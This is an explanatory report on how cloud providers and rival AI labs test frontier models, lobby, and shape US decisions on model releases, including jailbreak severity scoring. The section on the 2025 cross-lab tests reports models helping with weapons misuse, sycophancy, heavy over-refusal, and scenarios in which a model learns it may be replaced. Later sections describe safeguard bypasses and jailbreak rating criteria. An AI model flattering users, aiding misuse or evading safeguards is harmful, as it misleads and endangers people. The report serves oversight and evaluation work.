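Officials should be more careful when a provider reports no problems. In the invented example, the investor does not report 8 of the 20 serious flaws, twice as many as the rival. If Amazon and Google report nothing about Anthropic's next model, that will be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

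## How else do cloud providers and rival labs take part in testing a lab's models?

Amazon tested Fable 5 after Anthropic released it, and no published agreement set out what Amazon should do with its findings. Cloud providers and rival labs have also tested or reviewed frontier models under agreements they made in advance. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint board to review models before release. Anthropic gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers, tested each other's models.

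### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The board reviewed models that reached capability thresholds the two companies had agreed on. It did this before a model's first release or before "downstream deployment", for example when Microsoft wanted to build the model into a product. Staff from both companies documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including any red-teaming and outside evaluations. By the time of the paper, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

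Microsoft then did a second review, without OpenAI, of the finished product. A model can behave differently inside a product because the provider adds its own instructions, filters and limits. In Bing Chat, its search chatbot built on GPT-4, Microsoft capped the number of exchanges per session, for example, to stop conversations from drifting.

A host with this much access before release should be able to catch problems that an outside tester would find only later. But in describing the board, Microsoft did not name its members, give the thresholds, explain how the board reached decisions or say whether either company could block a release that the other wanted. Each company could check the other's work, but both had strong reasons to release, since Microsoft needed OpenAI's models for its products and OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power.

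### The GPT-4 test in India

The best-known test of the board's authority came in 2022, when Microsoft tried out a new version of Bing on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2024 New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald that he had been told Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

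Microsoft's account of its tests in India has changed. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". In 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which relays a New Yorker investigation.

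The claim that approval was missing comes mainly from former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team from 2021 to 2024, gave stronger evidence when she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her account is probably right, since Microsoft has confirmed that it used GPT-4.

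Shaw also said that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dated the board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models they had covered. The companies may have reorganised or renamed the board, but outsiders cannot tell which body should have approved the India test or what rules it followed.

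Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the same process would later have to handle more powerful models. TechCrunch reports that the India deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The known consequences fell on OpenAI's chief executive, although Microsoft had run the test.

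OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of publicly launching the new Bing, a chatbot that used the unreleased GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. In early 2023, Microsoft wanted a product that could compete with Google's search engine. In June 2026, by contrast, it was the cloud provider, Amazon, that raised the alarm about a model its partner wanted to keep online.

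It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention it when they announced new terms for their partnership in October 2025. OpenAI formed its own safety and security committee in 2024, which may have taken over some of the board's work. Microsoft also depends less on the board because it now trains its own models and rents computing to Anthropic. If the board no longer exists, Microsoft can still review its own products, but it may have no formal say before OpenAI releases a model elsewhere.

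### Who verifies a claim to have reached AGI?

Microsoft and OpenAI have also had to agree on who would judge whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2024) reported that, under the original arrangement, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Because Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology by declaring that OpenAI had built it.

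In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Their announcement did not name the experts or explain who would choose them. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI.

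Microsoft therefore had a financial interest in a late verdict, and OpenAI had an interest in an early one. But Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, and confirmation of AGI might have raised the value of those shares. A panel is clearly better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's directors, but only if neither company can fill it with friendly experts.

The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which are subject to a total cap, now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. This removes the most direct way the panel's verdict could cost Microsoft money. Removing the financial stakes may do more to make a judgement impartial than finding better judges. The panel would also have judged only how capable a model was, not whether it was safe to release.

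### What Project Glasswing gave the cloud providers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 12 partners, all US technology or financial firms whose systems support critical infrastructure, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon and Microsoft were among them, and Anthropic also counts Google as a partner. About 40 more US software companies joined after Anthropic consulted American security agencies.

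The partners were to use Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers found them, so they were mainly testing their software rather than the model. An engineer who uses Mythos every day may still notice it helping with something it should refuse, but the programme did not depend on anyone looking for such failures.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic offered partners and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits. It asked partners to share what they learned with each other where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. But the contracts are not public, so outsiders don't know whether a partner that found a weakness in Mythos had to tell Anthropic first, or whether a confidentiality clause limited what the partner could tell a government.

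Partners had no known power to delay a release. Anthropic decided which companies got Mythos, at times with the government's approval. A cloud provider could presumably refuse to sell a model on its own platform, but Anthropic could still offer it directly and through other clouds.

Amazon's tests in June 2026 almost certainly did not depend on Glasswing. The researchers tested Fable 5, which was already on general release, so they did not need early access. They might have learned where to look from two months of work with Mythos, but any skilled customer could have run the same prompts.

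Amazon may instead have been testing Fable 5 because it sold the model to its cloud customers. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon has publicly said so, and Herrera and Nolan do not say in which role the researchers were working. They could have been checking a product on Amazon's platform, comparing it with Amazon's own security tools or doing general research. Their role matters because a reseller's contract might require it to report flaws privately, whereas an ordinary customer might have agreed only to Anthropic's standard terms. The public evidence makes Glasswing an unlikely basis for the testing, but it does not show that Amazon acted as a host.

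When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks. A cloud provider that finds a jailbreak can now report it to Anthropic and expect officials to hear about it, as long as Anthropic agrees that it is significant.

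### Two rivals test each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025 and published their findings in parallel that August. Each lab used tests it had developed for its own models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab gave the other access to its models through an API and relaxed some of their external safeguards, such as filters that would have blocked the test questions. This let the testers see how the models themselves behaved, but it made the results less representative of what ordinary customers would encounter.

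OpenAI tested whether the Claude models would invent facts, resist jailbreaks and follow a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time on some of the factual questions, which limited their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, refused less often and made more mistakes. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, but did slightly better than o3 at putting the developer's instructions first.

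Anthropic mainly tested how models behave in invented situations, such as when a user asks for help with a crime or the model is given evidence that someone plans to replace it. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than Claude did, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. It judged o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

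Rivals have a reason to make each other look bad. Here each lab also published results that favoured its competitor, which gives some reason to believe its findings. But each lab knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, so both may have softened their criticism. Fear of retaliation probably discourages false accusations, but it could also discourage true ones.

The labs warned against reading the results as an exact comparison. Each knew its own models much better and had designed its tests around them, so a rival's model might fail because a test was poorly suited to it. A model may also behave differently in an invented situation than it would with a real user. Both labs have since released much more capable models, so the results are limited as evidence about Fable 5 or its current competitors.

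The arrangement also depends on the labs' goodwill. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, Wired reported. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but this exception was voluntary and Anthropic could end it.

### What a provider checks before it sells a lab's model

Amazon and Microsoft both publish safety policies for powerful models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. Most of the companies test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and promise stronger safeguards if it has. Amazon's policy covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and automated AI research. Microsoft, whose policy covers similar dangers, rates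 a model's abilities in each area as low, medium, high or critical.

Microsoft rates a model as "medium" on weapons if it gives an expert some help in developing a known threat. It rates the model "high" if it meaningfully helps an expert create a new threat, or helps someone with moderate scientific training create a known one. Microsoft's and Amazon's policies both include conditions for halting a model's deployment. Microsoft's policy also includes conditions for halting development, which METR did not find in Amazon's.

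These policies would matter a great deal for Claude if they covered every model a provider sells, but Amazon's appears to cover only models Amazon builds, such as Nova. It applies when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a threshold, and then requires "the development team" to add safeguards. Claude's development team works for Anthropic, so Amazon's policy cannot bind it. Still, the phrase "an Amazon frontier model" does not expressly exclude hosted models, and Amazon may check them under rules it has not published.

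Microsoft's position is also uncertain. The passages METR quotes refer to "a model" without specifying who built it. Microsoft's 2023 paper is more helpful, because it described several checks that applied to different things:

| Check described by Microsoft in 2023 | What it covered | Did it reach models Microsoft had not built? |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the joint board | Models above the agreed thresholds | Yes, OpenAI's |
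| Microsoft's own later review | Models as used in a Microsoft product | Yes, if Microsoft put them in a product |
| Red-teaming by Microsoft's AI Red Team | Generative AI products rated high risk | Yes, if they were part of such a product |
| Testing by outside experts before release | New, highly capable models that Microsoft might train | No |
| Content filters | OpenAI's models on Azure, and Llama 2 | Yes |

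Microsoft's hosting of Meta's Llama 2 is the clearest example of a host adding protection to another company's model. By default, Microsoft screened prompts and answers for harmful content. Such a filter can block a harmful answer on Microsoft's platform, but it doesn't measure what the model could do without the filter.

Microsoft seems to have checked models most thoroughly when it put them in its own products. That makes commercial sense, because customers will blame Microsoft if Bing gives a dangerous answer. When a customer rents Claude through a cloud platform to build a separate application, the provider may do much less checking, and the customer would then depend mostly on Anthropic's testing and safeguards.

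Amazon's researchers found the flaw only after Fable 5's release, which also raises doubts about how much testing is done before a model goes on sale. Amazon may have tested it earlier and found nothing, or may have relied on Anthropic. If hosts want credit as an extra safeguard, they should at least publish which tests they run on other companies' models before selling them.

### What outsiders could check

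The three arrangements gave the outside company very different kinds of access, and none gave outsiders a full record of what it found.

| Arrangement | Who consented | Access | Who could block a release | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft and OpenAI | Internal documents and test results before release | Unclear; the India test reportedly went ahead without approval | The board's reviews are not public |
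| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and each partner | Mythos models, for defensive security work | Anthropic; partners had no known veto | Anthropic promised a report; partners' reporting rights are unclear |
| Anthropic and OpenAI exercise | Both labs | Models through an API, with some safeguards relaxed | Nobody; the models were already public | Each lab published its findings about the other |

The 2025 exercise was the easiest to check because both labs named the models, described their tests and published their conclusions. Other researchers could ask the same models similar questions while the models were still available. They could not fully repeat the work because they lacked some of the labs' private tests and faced safeguards that the labs had relaxed for each other. But each lab knew its own models well enough to spot a serious mistake and had good reason to point it out.

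The Deployment Safety Board had access to much better information, but outsiders had to trust the two companies to use it. It took years, and the help of former employees, journalists and a lawsuit, to establish even that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India. A short public notice of each review, with the model's name, the date and the decision, would have exposed the missing approval without revealing trade secrets.

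## How do cloud providers influence government decisions about labs?

A cloud provider that wants to influence a government decision about a lab can call a cabinet member, brief security officials, hire lobbyists, respond to a public consultation or go to court. It may also sell services to the officials it is talking to, or sit on a committee that advises them. The quickest of these methods leave the least evidence for outsiders to check.

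### Calls, briefings and lobbying law

Jassy's call to Bessent left no public record, and outsiders know of it only because people spoke to journalists. Axios wrote that officials were making decisions about models through "improvised channels" and warned that AI's future might depend on "who can get the government's attention first".

Security briefings are usually just as private, but for a better reason, since publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. Cloud providers also defend huge networks, so officials have good reason to listen to them. But a lab cannot rebut evidence it has not seen, and on 12 June Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Labs also brief officials privately. After the episode, Anthropic promised to give the government its threat reports before publishing them.

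The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, the main US law on lobbying, requires a company that employs its own lobbyists to file a report every quarter. The company must estimate what it spent on lobbying, name its lobbyists, and list the bills and executive actions they worked on and the agencies they contacted. It does not have to name the officials they contacted, give dates or reveal what anyone said.

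A chief executive's call can fall outside these rules. The Act counts an employee as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months, and Jassy almost certainly doesn't meet that test. Companies have to list only the agencies their lobbyists contacted, so Jassy could call the Treasury without Amazon having to list it. The Act also exempts written information that an official specifically requested. If officials asked for Amazon's test report, that exemption probably covers it, so the dispute over who approached whom also has some legal importance.

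Even a complete lobbying filing reveals little about influence. It shows how much a company spent and which subjects it lobbied on, but not which side it took or whether it changed a decision, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

### What the three providers spent

Amazon's spending on federal lobbying has barely changed during the AI boom. It spent $4.3 million in the third quarter of 2023 (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023), $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025), and $4.4 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* relays Bloomberg's totals for all of 2025.

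| Company | July–Sept 2023 | July–Sept 2025 | All of 2025 | Jan–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $4.3m | $4.4m | $17.9m | $4.4m |
| Google | $3.0m | $3.6m | $13.1m (Alphabet) | $2.9m, or $4.1m for Alphabet |
| Microsoft | $2.3m | $2.0m | – | $2.6m |
| Source | Axios | Axios | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* | Axios; Issue One |

The higher Alphabet figure and the Microsoft figure for early 2026 come from the campaign group Issue One, as relayed by Tech Oversight, a critic of the industry. The two Google figures may differ because one covers Google and the other its whole parent company. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet had 88 lobbyists that quarter, or about one for every six members of Congress.

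The labs have been catching up with cloud providers in lobbying spending. Anthropic's first year as a registered lobbying client was 2023. In the third quarter of that year, it spent at least $50,000, and Amazon spent up to 86 times as much. By early 2026, Amazon was spending less than three times as much as Anthropic. Anthropic then spent a record $2.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, which cites The Verge.

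The totals cover everything a company lobbies on, including taxes, trade and privacy, so they don't show how much was spent on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts AI work separately and reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from it in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google leading the count. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists the main subjects in mid-2026 as data centres, rules for releasing new models, and whether developers should publish their models' weights. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the newspaper that companies were seeking government support for the industry as much as they were trying to deter regulation.

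Cloud providers and labs both need more data centres, so they want much the same thing from government on that issue. They might easily disagree about how strictly the government should test new models before release. None of these accounts covers what Amazon, Google or Microsoft asked for on testing, and the companies would not have to disclose it in a quarterly filing.

### Contracts, consultations and committee seats

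Government cloud contracts bring a provider's staff into regular contact with officials. The public can usually look up the value of an unclassified contract but not what staff and officials discuss during the work. Contracts also give companies a reason to lobby. Amazon spent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2018 than in any previous quarter, while it was competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Seattle Times' *Amazon breaks its record for lobbying in 3Q*. Amazon was considered the front-runner, but the Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019 and cancelled the contract two years later.

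Formal consultations leave a much better record. When an agency proposes a rule, it normally publishes the comments it receives and names the companies that sent them. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that AI regulation was increasingly taking shape through consultations and committees, and that the government was seeking new members for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Federal law generally requires agencies to publish the membership of such committees and hold their meetings in public. The committee's first members, appointed in 2022, included executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

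A committee works too slowly for a crisis, though. Officials issued the order against Anthropic about a day after Jassy's warning, which was too little time for any comment period.

### Microsoft takes Anthropic's side against the Pentagon

Court filings are the most open way for cloud providers to influence government decisions about labs, and Microsoft used one in March 2026 to help Anthropic. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon and Anthropic then fell out over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of Claude. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk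 on 3 March. His department then gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon said in early March that they would keep offering Claude for non-defence work. Amodei had argued that one of the laws Hegseth invoked was too narrow to affect business outside Pentagon contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. All three providers were still selling Claude in June, when the export controls interrupted sales of Fable 5.

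Microsoft went further than the others. The day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft filed a brief asking a federal judge in San Francisco to temporarily block the designation, GeekWire reported. Microsoft argued that contractors had built Claude into products they supplied to the military and would have to alter those products immediately, although the Pentagon had given itself about six months. Microsoft also agreed with Anthropic that the government should not use AI for domestic mass surveillance or let machines start a war. The New York Times called the brief "a remarkable act" for such a large government contractor.

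The brief also protected Microsoft's own business. Microsoft had launched Copilot Cowork, a product built on Claude, a day earlier. It had also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which had agreed to spend at least $30 billion on Azure. Anthropic was therefore Microsoft's supplier and customer as well as its rival, though Gizmodo's *Microsoft Backs Anthropic in Pentagon Fallout Despite Heated Rivalry* presented the brief as help for a rival. Microsoft's interest doesn't make its argument about the deadlines wrong. The argument was public, so anyone could check it and the government's lawyers could answer it. Anthropic could not answer Jassy when he spoke to Bessent.

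Amazon had invested more in Anthropic than Microsoft had promised, but had taken no public position on the lawsuit when GeekWire wrote about it. It may have wanted to protect its government contracts, although Microsoft had many too. Amazon may also have argued for Anthropic in private. Thirty-seven engineers and researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic separately from their employers.

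The courts reached different conclusions because Hegseth relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under one of them. That law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", a term that did not describe Anthropic. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She made her order permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

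On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant threats such as foreign sabotage. She wrote that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk the label, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

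CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, objected a week later. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the court had widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Companies can criticise the government through trade associations without signing anything themselves. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the designation still applied to defence contractors.

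Microsoft's brief probably had little effect on these outcomes. It focused on the cost to contractors, which judges consider when deciding whether to grant a temporary order. The final rulings depended mostly on what Congress meant by "supply chain risk" and on Anthropic's constitutional rights.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and that the industry wanted 14. Trump later signed a version with 30. *White House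 Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the signed order was otherwise very close to a draft Politico published in May.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not require developers to do anything. Trump gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified and, if it did, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval before release.

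The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before its public launch. In Project Glasswing, such partners included cloud providers. Under the new scheme, the government and the developer would choose trusted partners together. A provider that wants early access to a lab's next model would therefore have reason to win over officials as well as the lab.

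Trump also told the Treasury Secretary to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily, and Anthropic has said it will. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate searches for software vulnerabilities, verify reported ones, and decide which to fix first. Cloud providers are obvious candidates to join because so much software runs on their machines. But the order describes software flaws rather than gaps in a model's safeguards, so it is unclear whether the clearinghouse would handle a report about a jailbreak.

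It is hard to tell how much the cloud companies shaped the order. Anthropic says it worked with the government for about ten weeks in the spring as officials developed their approach, and it lists the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices among those involved. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not seem to have published a comparable account. A president does not have to invite comments on a draft executive order, so there are no submissions to read. Axios reports that Bessent helped get the order finished. He was also the cabinet member who took Jassy's call nine days after Trump signed the order.

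### GPT-5.6 and the question of who gained

OpenAI was preparing to release its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic was negotiating with the White House over Fable 5. At the start of July, GPT-5.6 was still on hold and OpenAI was talking to government technical staff every day, a source told Axios. The source said OpenAI had no insight into Anthropic's talks, so OpenAI may have had to guess what standard officials would apply.

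OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models widely later that month, after what *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls "a government-mandated preview". "Mandated" seems inconsistent with Trump's order, which created only a voluntary scheme and gave agencies until August to design it. Most likely, officials asked for the preview and OpenAI agreed, having just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. If so, the June export controls made it harder for labs to refuse a scheme that is officially voluntary.

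The same article, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and of a review that might let only a few developers' models through. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board. Amazon might benefit from such a result through its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, so on this point the warning does not obviously favour Amazon.

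OpenAI gained most clearly from the Pentagon dispute. It announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the designation, and Sam Altman later admitted the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, stood to profit from that deal even as it defended Anthropic in court.

The June shutdown probably helped OpenAI less. Some customers may have moved from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5, but no published figures show how many, and OpenAI could not freely sell its newest model for much of that time. OpenAI's next release was also delayed after Amazon warned officials about Anthropic's model, which weakens the idea that a provider could help one lab by reporting another.

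### Cloud providers as regulators' intermediaries

In all these episodes the providers chose when to approach the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving providers formal duties instead. Governments would use them as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would protect labs' models from theft, keep records of heavy computing use and check whether labs had reported accurately. In some cases they would also cut off a customer that broke the rules.

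The main reason for governments to get information about labs from cloud providers is that they otherwise depend on labs' reports about themselves, which labs have growing incentives to distort. Only a few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, and each typically serves several labs, so a regulator would have few firms to deal with. Providers already collect most of the necessary information in order to send bills and keep their machines running.

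A provider can estimate the size of a training run without reading the lab's code:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of that speed in use

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that to reach it, a lab would need to run around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of full speed. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, so the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶, and somewhat fewer chips would be enough. By the same calculation, the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1, the data centre Anthropic rents from SpaceX, could pass the threshold in just over two weeks even if none were faster than an H100.

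The pattern of traffic between chips also helps a provider tell training from ordinary use. But the provider cannot see what data the lab trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. To check these things, it would need access to the lab's code and data, or special hardware that lets the lab prove one fact while keeping the rest secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

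A lab might try to avoid the threshold by splitting a training run among several clouds. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a lab would need more than ten large providers to keep each share small enough. They also suggest that providers could exchange information about such customers, but warn that this might raise antitrust problems. In Anthropic's case, Amazon, Google and SpaceX would be sharing information about the training of a model that competes with their own.

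Heim and colleagues took the conflict of interest seriously but focused on collusion. They wrote that when a provider and a lab are partners or the same company, both gain from rapid progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They proposed outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers. Governments could also license providers, inspect companies that run their own data centres, or use antitrust law against the closest partnerships.

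A provider that competes with its customer might have the opposite incentive, to report violations too quickly. SpaceX, for example, would be monitoring Anthropic's training runs while its own AI arm competed with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues suggested an appeals process, formal rules about when a provider may cut a lab off, and limits like those some industries place on companies that compete on their own platforms. They expected little effect on competition overall because the scheme would cover only the largest providers and customers. That is not very reassuring, since those companies are the most likely to be both hosts and rivals.

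The proposal is strongest where providers would only count computing operations. A regulator can compare the reported number with invoices and electricity use, so a biased provider would find it hard to misreport. Deciding whether to cut off a lab takes far more judgement, and a mistake would do the lab far more harm.

The United States began to build part of this scheme and then largely stopped. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. American labs such as Anthropic would have reported their own training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. Commerce may still have authority to revive the customer-identification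 requirement, because it also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, but the department does not seem to have issued a final rule. Trump's June 2026 order mentions neither the customer-identification nor the reporting duty. Cloud providers therefore appear to have no general federal duty to report a lab's training runs.

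## Who decides how serious a reported jailbreak is?

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no common way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it worked on few tasks, while David Sacks described the source, calling Amazon a credible partner. Neither description was enough to decide whether the models had to go offline, because an attacker might gain a great deal from a narrow jailbreak and very little from a universal one.

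Officials also had no way to compare the finding with others. Anthropic had disclosed another jailbreak of Fable 5 in its model card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the safeguards within hours for single questions and within days for longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. That sounds at least as serious as what Amazon found, but Amazon's report was the one that led to an export order. AISI may have obtained less dangerous material, but without a shared scale, nobody could show whether officials had treated the two findings consistently.

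For ordinary software flaws, security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts a flaw's features into a score from 0 to 10. Scores for jailbreaks existed too, but they could leave out the question at the centre of the June dispute. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that collects reports of flaws in AI models, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average quality of the answers)

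The formula has no term for what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. A technique that made every company's models answer fully on every subject would score 10, even if library books contained the same answers.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) within about two days of restoring Fable 5, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (3 July 2026). *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the proposal to CVSS and reports that Anthropic worked on the draft with its Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon therefore helped write a scale for findings like the one it had just reported.

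The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four criteria:

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
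| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skill and effort to turn the technique into an attack | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

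The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can go up but not down. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: the model has revealed something severe in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to repair the safeguard; or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another one. But if capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy the technique is.

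Capability gain therefore matters most, and Anthropic measures it against the tools and information attackers already have. These include vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploit code and "comparable publicly deployed resources". A jailbreak scores lower if its answers are often wrong, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the correct ones.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of programs use. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same result today would give attackers no new capability because every scanner already detects the flaw.

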